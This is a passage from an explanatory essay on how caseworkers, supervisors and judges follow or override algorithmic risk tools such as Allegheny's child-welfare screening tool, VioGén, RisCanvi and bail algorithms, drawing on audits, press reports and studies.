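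Poland's government abolished profiling in 2019 for other reasons. The Supreme Audit Office had found that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination, partly because it scored women differently from men. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the tool could use, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. According to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), campaigners from the digital rights group Panoptykon had helped persuade the human rights commissioner to bring the case.

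ITA's *Human in the Loop* (2025), the notice for a December 2025 seminar by Sztandar-Sztanderska, describes the Polish findings as evidence that frontline staff over-relied on algorithmic advice. That fairly describes their decisions but would be misleading about their beliefs, since many of them left profiles in place despite having a low opinion of the algorithm that had produced them.

### One button to accept in the UK Home Office

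The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend cases for officials to act on, including those of people who may face removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool under freedom of information law and published its findings in October 2024. The Guardian reported the following month that, according to the training manuals, officials who rejected a recommendation about returning someone had to tick boxes and write an explanation. To accept it, they clicked a button and confirmed that they had updated the case on other systems.

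The Home Office said that a person reviewed every recommendation. Privacy International worried that officials would approve recommendations without much thought because rejecting them took so much more work. The manuals clearly show the difference in effort, but not how strongly it affects decisions. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often officials reject recommendations and how often they would do so if both options took equally long.

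The official may also see a wrong choice about which case to handle first as minor, because someone else will later decide on removal. That gives her less reason to spend time writing an objection, even though being at the top of the list may be what starts the process for the person concerned.

### VioGén and RisCanvi

Police in Spain have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner or former partner. After interviewing the woman, an officer answers about 35 questions, and the software assigns a risk level from negligible to extreme, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers may raise the level but not lower it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that, according to officials, police accepted the software's result about 95 percent of the time.

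The rule against lowering the level guards against the more dangerous mistake, which is underestimating the risk. It also prevents officers from correcting a level they think is too high, so the 95 percent must include some of those cases. Fear of blame gives officers a reason to raise the level often, because a woman's death after a low rating is a very visible error. The Times reported that the system rated Lobna Hemid as low risk in 2022 and that her husband killed her seven weeks later. Officers may not raise the level more often partly because a higher level obliges the police to do more with limited staff. In that case, much of the burden of an override comes after the officer has submitted it, and a simpler form would not reduce it.

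Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as violent reoffending or failing to return from temporary leave. Its results inform decisions about leave and parole. According to press reports from 2021, staff disagreed with the algorithm in only about 3.2 percent of cases. Prison psychologists, educators and social workers repeat the assessments every few months, so they are under much less time pressure than a Polish counsellor with 4 minutes. Time pressure alone therefore can't explain why they disagree so rarely.

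Staff may rarely disagree with the tool partly because they supply much of the information it uses. A psychologist who has just rated a prisoner as impulsive and hostile will seldom be surprised by a high-risk result.

| Tool | Main source of the tool's information | Share of results that staff changed or rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Counsellors' entries from the interview | 0.58% |
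| RisCanvi | Staff assessments and prison records | about 3% |
| VioGén | Officers' answers after the interview | about 5% |
| AFST, automatic screen-in flags | Administrative records | 39% |

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is the exception in both columns. Its score comes from records that the call screener did not write, so it can conflict with what she has just heard on the phone. This comparison is only suggestive, because the Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk reports, VioGén allows changes in only one direction, and the agencies differ in many other ways. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high agreement rate as proof that a procedure intimidates staff, since some of the agreement comes from officials accepting scores based on their own earlier answers.

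### What friction is good for

An override that takes no effort also has dangers. If Polish counsellors could have changed profiles with a click, a counsellor with too many clients might have moved the most demanding ones to profile III, where she would hardly have to see them. Requiring a typed reason makes this harder, because she would not want the ministry to read that she moved clients to save herself time. It also gives some protection against overrides based on a counsellor's impression of a client's attitude in a four-minute conversation.

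Friction can improve decisions even when officials act in good faith, because a caseworker who has to give a reason may notice that she doesn't have one, as Kentucky's judges may have done. If her vague impressions are usually worse than the tool's predictions, the form prevents more mistakes than it causes. However, it favors reasons that are quick to write down, whether or not they are good. In the example with fixed appointments, the caseworker kept the override she could justify after a skim and lost the three that depended on careful reading.

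Written reasons also help the people who run the tool find out what it leaves out. The Polish questionnaire's list of 22 obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness or a criminal record, although jobseekers often mentioned them. If hundreds of counsellors had given homelessness as their reason for changing a profile, the ministry would have known to add it. The ministry produced a report on the reasons for changing profiles in 2014. But when staff change fewer than one profile in 100, such a report covers only the cases that someone thought worth the trouble.

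Agencies can keep many of these benefits by requiring the form for decisions with serious consequences instead of for disagreements with the algorithm. Poland could have required counsellors to give a short reason for placing anyone in profile III, whether or not the algorithm had suggested it. That would have discouraged them from using the profile to get rid of demanding clients, and made them think before accepting the result that did the most harm if it was wrong. With only 4 minutes for an interview, they would still have needed more time to write anything useful.

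Requiring a form only from staff who override the tool also leaves a one-sided record. In the example, a reviewer checking the caseworker's 20 decisions would find a written reason for the one mistake she corrected but nothing about the three she let stand.

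## What happens when supervisors count overrides

In Allegheny County, a supervisor who closes a report under the high-risk protocol has to write down her reasons, and the county counts these overrides. Writing the reasons makes every override slower. The count can make an override risky for the supervisor if the office has already made many that month, regardless of the facts of the case.

Kawakami and colleagues studied this most closely. They visited the hotline twice within two weeks, about five years after the tool's launch, and spent roughly 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Screeners took 32 calls while the researchers watched, and seven led to a recommendation that used the tool. Two supervisors made another 14 decisions. The researchers asked staff to think aloud as they decided.

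### A limit that nobody had announced

Staff had attended or heard about monthly meetings where an internal analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the protocol. They weren't sure whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they felt that they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure most high-risk reports went to investigation.

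Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes followed the tool against their own judgment. A common example was a family with a long history in the county's records and a new allegation that sounded mild. One supervisor said screeners asked whether they had to send such a report for investigation. The supervisor would talk it through with them, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

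Part of this account matches the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The department wrote that it documents and reviews overrides, and that child welfare leaders look at monthly quality reports on the tool. It also wrote that its default settings had led to "only minimal additional concurrence with the model", and that it was considering "a stronger approach" for the highest and lowest scores.

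Staff were therefore right that managers were watching and wanted more agreement. But the department mentioned no limit on overrides, and the researchers report only what staff believed about one, so the limit may not have existed. A manager could have ended the guessing by telling staff what the limit was, or that there wasn't one.

### Complaints from caseworkers

One supervisor told the researchers that caseworkers had complained about having to investigate high-risk reports that the supervisor had sent them only because of pressure from above. Answering them was "tricky", because the county hides the score from caseworkers so that it can't influence the investigation. As a result, they can't see the reason for a visit that may look pointless.

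Researchers watched the same supervisor close a report with a middling score of 13 to avoid burdening caseworkers. No protocol applied at that score, so the decision would not have counted as an override. If caseworkers can handle only so many families, pressure to investigate the flagged reports may lead staff to close more of the others. Closing a report because caseworkers are busy isn't based on anything the supervisor has learned about the child, though the county might still welcome these closures because the other reports have lower scores.

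One screener guessed that if the hotline always followed the tool, the county would have to hire at least 50 percent more caseworkers.

### Reasons that staff saw no point in writing

The tool's designers wanted the override form to slow supervisors down and make them reflect. They also hoped the reasons supervisors gave would reveal wrong scores. Staff found the form tedious, and some agreed with a high score partly to avoid filling it out.

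They also doubted that anyone used what they wrote. One supervisor usually got no acknowledgement and considered the form a waste of time. Others got replies but found them unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one participant said. In this person's experience, the replies mostly explained why the score was right.

The Associated Press reported in *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022) that the county had confirmed that, for more than two years, a technical glitch sometimes showed staff the wrong scores. The county said it had fixed the problem. Nothing links the glitch to the complaints that staff described, but an office that answers complaints by defending the score is likely to take longer to find such faults. In an early survey described in the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions*, nearly three-quarters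 of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did.

Staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they discussed the tool's failings with each other less than they used to. They also thought they had become less likely to disagree with it. They had grown used to the tool, and some had given up on improving it.

### The screener who had never changed a recommendation

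Interviews can miss some of a tool's influence. One screener said the score had never changed their recommendations. While researchers observed, the same screener was going to recommend closing a report, saw a high score and recommended investigation instead, explaining, "I have to recommend it."

This score was too low to trigger the protocol, so the screener could have closed the report without an override form. If the screener was responding to pressure, the pressure had spread to reports that the override count did not cover. The screener may instead have believed the score showed that the family was at risk, though "have to" sounds more like obligation. The screener may also have been more eager to be seen using the tool because a researcher was in the room.

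Seven observed recommendations are too few to show how often such changes happen. The study covers only one agency and 13 people, although that is a sizable share of the office, since the hotline had 23 call screener positions in 2019. It doesn't report how many of the 13 felt pressured. The evidence about the monthly meetings comes from staff, some of whom had only heard about them.

Staff also often agreed with the tool willingly. All four supervisors and some screeners said the score helped when they were unsure or, in one case, short of time. One screener valued it as a check on personal bias, for instance when deciding whether a dirty house was a danger to a child.

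### How agreement rose

Agreement with the high-risk protocol seems to have grown from 61 percent under the first version of the tool, which ran until November 2018. Stanford University's 2023 evaluation for the Allegheny County Department of Human Services covers the second version, from late October 2019. The evaluators compared this version with the period before the tool, using scores they calculated afterwards for the older reports.

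| Risk category | Investigated before the tool | Investigated under the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk protocol (software preselects screen-out) | 31% | 19% |
| Low | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | 47% | 40% |
| High | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol (software preselects screen-in) | 51% | 82% |

Before the tool, the hotline investigated about half of the children in each of the top two categories. Afterwards it investigated far more of those under the protocol but hardly any more of those in the "high" category, where staff saw a score and had no default to override. If the tool had worked mainly by informing staff, the investigation rate in the "high" category should have risen as well. The protocol therefore probably caused much of the increase, through some mix of the default, the form and the monitoring. The figures don't show how much each contributed, because all three applied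 to the same reports.

These are raw percentages, and a lot changed in the three years between the two periods. The county revised its policies, and the Covid-19 pandemic began partway through the second period. But the evaluators' adjusted estimates also show investigations becoming more likely only for children under the high-risk protocol. The rise from 61 to 82 percent is less certain, because the first figure is a percentage of referrals and the second is a percentage of children within clusters of referrals.

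### The county's response

The county says publicly that staff are free to disagree with the tool. In 2019 the department wrote that the tool does not dictate screening decisions "in any way". County officials told the Associated Press in 2022 that social workers can always override it. Both statements concern the formal power to override, which nobody at the hotline disputed. They don't address what staff thought would happen if they used that power too often.

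In its review of the research, Allegheny County DHS (2024) acknowledged the study's finding that some screeners felt pressured to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. It discussed this as part of how screeners think the tool is being used, along with their limited understanding of how it calculates scores. It did not say whether there was a limit on overrides or mention the monthly meetings.

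The Allegheny County Department of Human Services announced plans to give new staff a training module on the tool and to give screeners tailored feedback on which kinds of override improve decisions and which weaken them. This feedback would be a real change from discussing the number of overrides, if the department is willing to conclude that some of them were right. The department still describes the tool on its website as a support for professional judgment, but doesn't report there whether it carried out these plans.

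Since 2019, the county has widened its low-risk protocol. The protocol originally covered reports with a score below 11 in which every child was at least 12. By 2024 it covered scores up to 12 and children aged 7 and over. The default therefore applies to more families, and staff who disagree with it have more decisions to override.

### Ten families over the limit

Suppose 100 reports fall under the high-risk protocol in one month, and supervisors think 30 of them should be closed. Because they believe the analytics team will tolerate no more than 20 overrides, they close 20 reports and send the other ten for investigation against their own judgment. The recorded agreement rate for the month is 80 percent, although supervisors agreed with the protocol on only 70 percent of the reports.

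The figure would also be 80 percent if supervisors had felt no pressure and had doubted only 20 of the reports. It doesn't measure accuracy either. If the supervisors were right about the last ten reports, ten families go through needless investigations, but if they were wrong, ten children get help they would otherwise have missed. And if the analytics team would have accepted 30 overrides, all ten investigations happened because of a limit that didn't exist.

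A monthly limit can also make a family's treatment depend on the date. If one doubtful report arrives each day, supervisors use up their 20 overrides by the 20th of the month and then investigate everything. Take two reports like the clear cases in the earlier hotline example, where an override had a benefit of 9 to the official and a burden of 6. If one arrives on the 5th, the burden is still 6. On the 25th it might be 9.5, because the supervisor expects to have to answer for the override at the next meeting. She closes the first report and investigates the second, although the facts are identical.

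She could avoid this by saving her overrides for the clearest cases from the start. That would be fairer, but she would have to guess how many clear cases were still to come. Kawakami and colleagues do not report that anyone did either of these things, but monthly meetings about totals give staff a reason to do one or the other.

The count is even less informative about individuals when each person handles few cases. If a supervisor handles ten high-risk reports a month, and each has a 20 percent chance of being one she should close, she will override two a month on average. But in about one month in eight, she will override four or more by chance alone. If her manager questions her after such a month, she may become more cautious even though her judgment hasn't changed.

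Published override rates differ even for the same version of the tool. The review by Allegheny County DHS cites a 2018 study in which supervisors overrode about a quarter of what were then called mandatory screen-ins. The department's own count for the first version is 39 percent. The two figures may cover different periods or define a referral differently, which matters if a manager compares either one with a target.

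### Disagreement about what the hotline is for

An override count also treats all disagreements alike. According to Allegheny County DHS, supervisors closed so many high-risk reports partly because many involved older children and allegations that didn't feel like abuse or neglect to screening staff. These children scored high because of their long history with child protection and other services.

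One supervisor told Kawakami and colleagues that truancy, for example, "doesn't put a 15 or 16-year-old kid at high risk". The department disagreed, citing hospital data. Children with the top score were about 21 times as likely as those with the bottom score to go to hospital for a self-inflicted injury or suicide, though the rate in the top group was only 0.65 percent.

Both sides could be right, because they were talking about different dangers. The tool predicts removal from home within two years, while staff were asking whether the child was safe now. A supervisor might also accept that a truant teenager is at risk of self-harm and still think a child protection investigation is the wrong response. The department came close to agreeing when it wrote that it should consider how to divert such teenagers to services that suited them better. Until it diverts them, a supervisor who wants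 to help a teenager without investigating the family has to override the tool, and the monthly count includes her override with those of supervisors who thought the score was wrong.

Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies design measures of decision quality with the staff being assessed. Staff would be more likely to take such measures seriously, and they may notice harmful incentives early. The researchers also suggest feedback on both the strengths and weaknesses of workers' judgments, which staff at this hotline had rarely received.

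### What nobody noticed in 2017

Counties still have reason to review overrides. In late 2017, turnover and medical leave left the Allegheny hotline short of staff while calls were increasing. Screeners stopped following the full procedure and began sorting reports into three piles by how serious the allegations sounded, before running the tool. When staff did run it, sometimes a week or two later, some reports in the least serious pile received high-risk scores.

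Frontline managers didn't report the problem. The department had no monitoring that would have caught it, and later described itself as lucky to have found it. It then gave the hotline extra support and began tracking how long reports waited for a score and for a decision.

Monitoring delays avoids the trouble with counting overrides because it doesn't show a screener which decision her managers want. She can shorten a delay without changing her mind about any family, and a long delay is a problem whether the tool is right or wrong. The monitoring could still encourage her to rush.

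Managers also have good reasons to examine overrides. Allegheny County set the threshold for mandatory screen-ins to catch as many children as possible at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injuries from abuse. If supervisors could close those reports without a record and a child then died, the county wouldn't know whether the model had failed to flag the danger or staff had dismissed the warning. It also couldn't improve the policy, because it would never have seen the policy in use.

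Unexamined overrides can also conceal discrimination. In its 2024 review, the department cites research by Katherine Rittenhouse and two of the tool's developers. Before the tool was introduced, Black children were investigated more often than white children with similar scores, and the gap among the highest-risk referrals was 10.6 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the tool reduced that gap to 1.8 points. This suggests that staff treated children with similar risks differently by race when they had more freedom, although the evidence comes from people with a stake in the tool's success.

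Overrides can also narrow a racial gap. The Associated Press described a Carnegie Mellon University study that looked at all reported children instead of those with similar scores. Between August 2016 and May 2018, the tool's scores would have marked 32.5 percent of Black children for mandatory investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children. Hotline staff disagreed with the scores about a third of the time, which made the actual decisions less unequal.

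A total override rate would not have revealed either pattern. To find out whether its supervisors are correcting a bias or adding one, a county has to compare the families they make exceptions for with similar families who get no exception.

### Agencies that state a limit

Some agencies state how often they expect staff to override a tool. Since the early 1990s, the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a US charity, has helped counties detain fewer young people before their court dates. Staff in these counties score each arrested youth with a short screening tool, and the score indicates release, release with conditions or detention. Staff may override the result, usually with a supervisor's approval. The usual guidance is to keep overrides to roughly 15 to 20 percent. The reasoning is that too many exceptions would bring back the subjective decisions the tool was meant to replace, and the detention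 centre would fill up again.

US federal probation relies more on supervisors' approval than on override counts. Officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to decide how closely to supervise someone. An officer who wants a different level of supervision from the one the score indicates must record a reason and get a supervisor's approval. National policy also identifies groups for whom officers may depart from the score, such as people convicted of sex offences and people with severe mental illness. The aim is to keep other departures rare, so that the closest supervision goes to the people with the highest assessed risk.

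When the limit is stated, staff don't have to guess it or leave a safety margin below it. But even if the county in the worked example had announced its limit of 20, supervisors would still have investigated ten families against their own judgment. An approval rule avoids that problem as long as nobody counts a supervisor's approvals, because she can approve the thirtieth override of the month as easily as the first.

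The case for limiting overrides also depends on which mistakes staff already have reason to fear. When detention staff override a screening tool, they mostly do so to lock up a young person whom the score would have released. One would expect this from people who will be blamed if the young person commits a crime, so a limit on overrides counteracts their fear. The overrides that the analytics team discussed in Allegheny County were decisions to close a report. A supervisor who makes such a decision already risks blame if the child is later hurt, and counting overrides gives her a second reason to investigate.

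## Whether the overrides that pressure discourages are good decisions

A supervisor who worries about the monthly override count may follow a tool's recommendation to investigate a family when she would otherwise have closed the report. This is a worse decision only if closing the report would have been right. Pressure to follow a tool does harm when the overrides it prevents would have been better than the tool's proposals, and improves decisions when they would have been worse, even if staff resent the pressure.

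Whether pressure discourages good decisions depends on the quality of the marginal overrides, which staff would make without the pressure but don't make with it. Most research measures the quality of the average override, which can be very different.

### Two offices that lose ten overrides each

Suppose a tool recommends investigating 100 reports in each of two hotline offices, and supervisors in each office override it and close 30 of them. The agency then starts reviewing every override, and each office closes ten fewer. If a needless investigation and a wrongly closed report are equally bad, an override is worth making whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

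| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides before the review | 30, of which 22 are right (73%) | 30, of which 13 are right (43%) |
| Overrides that continue | 20, of which 18 are right | 20, of which 6 are right |
| Overrides that the review prevents | 10, of which 4 are right | 10, of which 7 are right |
| Change in correct decisions | 2 more | 4 fewer |

Most overrides in Office A are good, but the review still improves decisions because supervisors give up the overrides they were least sure about, and most of those were wrong. In Office B, the review makes decisions worse even though most overrides there are bad. Supervisors who are confident but often mistaken keep overriding as before, and the ones who stop are careful people who doubt themselves but are usually right.

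In the earlier model, *q* is the official's estimate that the tool is wrong, and *k* is the burden of an override. Raising *k* stops the overrides for which *q* was barely high enough. Those are the worst overrides only if officials' confidence matches their accuracy. Paperwork can also stop good overrides and leave only the easy ones, as the ten-minute form did.

Whether an override is a good decision also depends on how bad each mistake is. If wrongly closing a report is four times as bad as investigating needlessly, overrides to close must be right more than 80 percent of the time to do more good than harm. The overrides prevented in Office B would have been right 70 percent of the time, so by this standard the review improves decisions there too.

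### Comparing judges with an algorithm that releases as many people

The strongest evidence that overrides are often poor comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). The study found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better.

A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees with it about who is risky. Only the second reason involves her skill at predicting risk. The economists therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. If more of the people she released missed a hearing or were arrested again than under the algorithm, her overrides had made decisions less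 accurate.

The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if freed. The economists estimated this from other judges' decisions. The city they studied assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Take all the defendants whose scores fall below some cut-off, and suppose that three judges treat them as follows (the numbers are invented):

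| | Share of these defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70% | 12% |
| Middling judge | 80% | 13% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 14% |

Misconduct rises by 1 percentage point for every 10 points of extra release, so it should reach 15 percent if everyone below the cut-off is released. The algorithm would release all of them, so its estimated misconduct rate at this cut-off is 15 percent. Repeating the calculation for many cut-offs gives a rate to compare with each judge's own.

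The result depends on this extrapolation. Without using the random assignment, researchers could assume only that somewhere between none and all of the jailed defendants would have offended if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent. But the findings were similar when the economists extrapolated in other ways, and when they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only new arrests for violent crimes.

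*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* finds that judges' overrides raised misconduct on average by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent, compared with an algorithm that released as many people. Nearly 70 percent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

If most overrides are that poor, preventing a random selection of them would improve decisions, but pressure doesn't discourage overrides at random. Judges facing re-election gave up releases in particular, which put more people in jail. A comparison at equal release rates excludes that harm by design.

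### Who is overriding

The judges who beat the algorithm would be hard to identify from court statistics. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, at similar risk scores and for similar defendants. Their politics, demographics and years of experience were also similar, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A chief judge who counted overrides would therefore put about as much pressure on them as on the other judges.

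The better judges differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Judges in this city receive a report with the defendant's address, a detailed description of the charges and sometimes a pretrial officer's note of an aggravating factor, such as a perceived threat to the community. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict much more. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else who had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release. The increase in jailing had no detectable effect on misconduct.

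In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to set money bail. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay. They also ordered treatment or counselling much more often, so part of their advantage may come from helping defendants stay out of trouble rather than from predicting who would.

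At the Allegheny County hotline, too, a screener's experience isn't a reliable sign that an override is good. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared screeners who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the AFST was introduced with screeners who started later. The senior screeners followed the score less closely and sent far more referrals for investigation, even when the scores and other facts were similar. But when the glitch mentioned earlier produced wrong scores, the study found no evidence that senior screeners compensated for the errors any better than newer ones did.

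### What staff know that the tool doesn't

The glitch provides a rare test of whether staff can do better than a tool when it is wrong. Some database queries returned zeros for families that had records, so the wrong scores tended to be too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) also examined scores that were too low separately from those that were too high.

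Staff were good at catching dangers the tool had missed. When the displayed score was from 11 to 15 but the correct score was higher, they investigated almost 60 percent of referrals. When the displayed score was correct or too high, they investigated about 30 percent. Investigators, who don't see the score, then opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

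Staff were less good at dismissing false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all referrals the screen showed as mandatory screen-ins, and 57 percent of those it showed as mandatory by mistake. Some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons, but the wrong label probably still led to some needless investigations.

None of this proves that anyone noticed an error, because a screener who ignored the score and relied on the call and the records would also match the correct scores better than the wrong ones. The correct scores summarise those same records. Decisions overall moved closer to the correct scores after the AFST's launch, so the office wasn't ignoring the tool, but some screeners may have been. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could still open the original records and had learned to make decisions without a score. The later finding about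 senior screeners doesn't support the idea that experience working without a score helped.

A randomised trial in Colorado gives better evidence that people can add something to a score. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For randomly chosen households, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that, like the AFST's, predicted removal from home. For the rest, they saw no score. The county encouraged teams to consult the tool but didn't penalise them for ignoring it, and no score triggered a default decision.

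The trial followed 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022. Children in households with an available score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. They found no clear change in removals or in new reports about the same children, although the trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals.

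Teams with the score chose differently among families with similar scores, without investigating more families overall or more of the high-scoring ones. Investigators then found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited, compared with 6 percent without the score. If the teams had simply followed the score, they would have investigated more high-scoring children, so the improvement seems to have come from their own judgment, aided by the score. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where team members expressed uncertainty in their notes.

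The teams had the current allegation, a very important piece of information that the tool lacked. The score summarised the family's past. If someone clearly alleges sexual abuse of a child with no history, state law requires an investigation even though the score may be low. A child with a long history will probably get a high score even if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. When the score was available, teams' notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often, perhaps because the teams had less work piecing together the past.

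A bail judge has less to add than the Colorado teams because the algorithm already covers the defendant's age, criminal record and type of charge. Most judges also seem to misjudge the information it leaves out. This, along with the time available, may explain much of the contrast between the two settings. A judge often decides alone and in minutes, while a quarter of the Colorado teams' discussions lasted at least 15 minutes.

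### Judging officials by the tool's own standard

Studies can also disagree because they define a correct decision differently. In US federal probation, Thomas Cohen and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* (2020) that nearly all overrides of the Post Conviction Risk Assessment moved people to a higher risk level. The adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones, so if the standard is predictive accuracy, the overrides made the ratings worse overall.

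But many of these overrides concerned people convicted of sex offences, a group for whom national policy allows overrides. An officer may raise the level for such a person even if she doesn't expect him to reoffend. She may think a new offence would be so harmful that even a small risk deserves close supervision, or she may fear being blamed if she misses one. We can't tell from reoffending rates whether she was being sensibly cautious or protecting herself. Close supervision might also prevent some offences, which would make a justified override look needless.

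At the Allegheny hotline, correcting the data reversed a finding that the tool was more accurate than staff. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared staff who used the AFST with a hypothetical policy of following the score automatically. Judged by the outcomes that the tool predicts, the score alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. The county then sent the researchers corrected data. An *Extended Analysis* of the paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that the score was right for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent, and withdrew the claim that the tool was more accurate.

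Neither pair of figures is enough to establish whether staff made good decisions. Removal from home is one of the predicted outcomes, and an investigation can itself lead to removal, so the decision to investigate affects the outcome used to judge it. Staff were also assessing whether a child was safe at the time, so a supervisor who correctly judged a child safe counts as wrong if a court removes the child 20 months later for an unrelated reason.

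### Two findings about race that seem to conflict

Cheng and colleagues' main finding was about race, and it still held after the correction. The table uses the corrected figures, which cover reports that staff were free to close.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, investigating every child at 15 or above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
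| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Overrides appear to have removed more than half of the gap that the score alone would have produced. The comparison is slightly biased against the tool because the automatic policy investigates 58 percent of all children, more than staff did. However, the mandatory screen-ins alone, about 26 percent of children, would still have produced a gap of 11.7 points.

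One of the researchers, writing for the research lab GroupLens, described how staff explained the smaller racial gap. Most workers thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public agencies, as Black families in the county more often did. A few consciously tried to reduce racial disparities, but most said the smaller gap was a side effect of looking at each family's whole situation, which could mean disregarding a prison sentence from ten years ago.

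A smaller gap does not show that these overrides were accurate. If staff had closed a third of the mandatory screen-ins at random, the gap among those investigated under the flag would have fallen from 11.7 to 7.8 points, because the tool flags more Black children.

Using data from 2010 to 2020, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that the tool reduced a gap staff had created. Before the AFST, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two had the same risk score. The tool's introduction reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points, or 30 percent. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' 2024 review, cited earlier for its figures on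 race, relied on a draft of this study that put the reduction at 46 percent.

Both findings can be true because Cheng and colleagues compare staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with staff who had no tool. Staff using the tool could easily produce a smaller racial gap than either the tool or staff would alone. The tool scores more Black children as high-risk, which staff can partly offset. Before the tool, staff investigated Black children more often than white children with the same score, and the tool can partly offset that difference.

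Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, because the AFST was not designed to work without people. The comparison is still useful for describing the extreme case in which pressure stops every override, but it provides little evidence about a rule that would stop only a few.

Their own study is more informative about moderate pressure. The gap shrank mainly among high-risk referrals, where the default left supervisors less room to treat similar families differently. The researchers also found fewer missed cases and fewer needless investigations in both groups. However, they judged these errors by later removals, the outcome the tool predicts.

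The Colorado trial found a similar pattern among children with below-average scores. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children in this group far more often than other children in it, and with the tool this gap almost disappeared. Only 170 of the children in the trial were Black, so the size of the change is very uncertain. If the county had followed the score alone, it would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than its staff did, with no sign that this would have further reduced harm to them.

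### Children just above the threshold

These studies mostly compare all of an official's overrides with none, or one system with another. To learn about the overrides that pressure discourages, researchers need data on children whose reports staff would have closed if the agency had not made closing them harder.

*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) comes closest to testing whether these overrides are good decisions. It compares children just above and just below a threshold that makes an investigation the default. Risk is nearly the same on both sides, so the extra investigations above the threshold involve children whom staff would have screened out just below it. In the two months after the referral, the children above the threshold had fewer injuries and more preventive medical care. Their parents were also more likely to go to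 jail, which the researchers take as a sign that investigators discovered crimes in the home.

The closures that the default prevented seem to have been worse decisions for these children's health than the investigations that replaced them. This finding applies only to cases near the threshold, where staff have less reason to expect danger than at the highest scores. It also can't show whether the default worked through blame, paperwork or habit.

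Grimon and Mills doubt that a similar default would have helped much in Colorado. Among children with the top score of 20 whose reports the teams closed, those in the group without the tool later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with only 0.1 in the group with the tool. Teams that could see the score apparently identified most of the children in serious danger without a mandate, so mandatory investigations would have prevented little further harm. The difference between the groups is only weakly significant (p = 0.070) because few children had a score of 20.

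These findings may reflect a real difference between the agencies. A team of five that discusses a high score and still closes the report may have better reasons than a supervisor working through a queue alone. If so, pressure to investigate would do more good when a supervisor decides alone than when a team decides together.

The studies also leave out much of what families lose. Suppose a default leads a county to investigate 100 more families, and two of those investigations each prevent an injury to a child while the other 98 are needless. Closing all 100 cases would have been a bad decision on average if the county thinks an injury is more than 49 times as bad as a needless investigation, and a good one otherwise.

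## How staff ignore a tool or enter data to get the score they want

An override leaves a record that a supervisor can count or question. Officials who dislike a tool can avoid leaving this record by ignoring its output and deciding as they did before, or by changing the information they enter until the tool gives the result they want. Ignoring a tool is easiest for officials with high standing and little supervision, such as judges. It is much harder for a hotline supervisor in Allegheny County, whose managers review overrides of the high-risk protocol.

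### Officials who feared being watched

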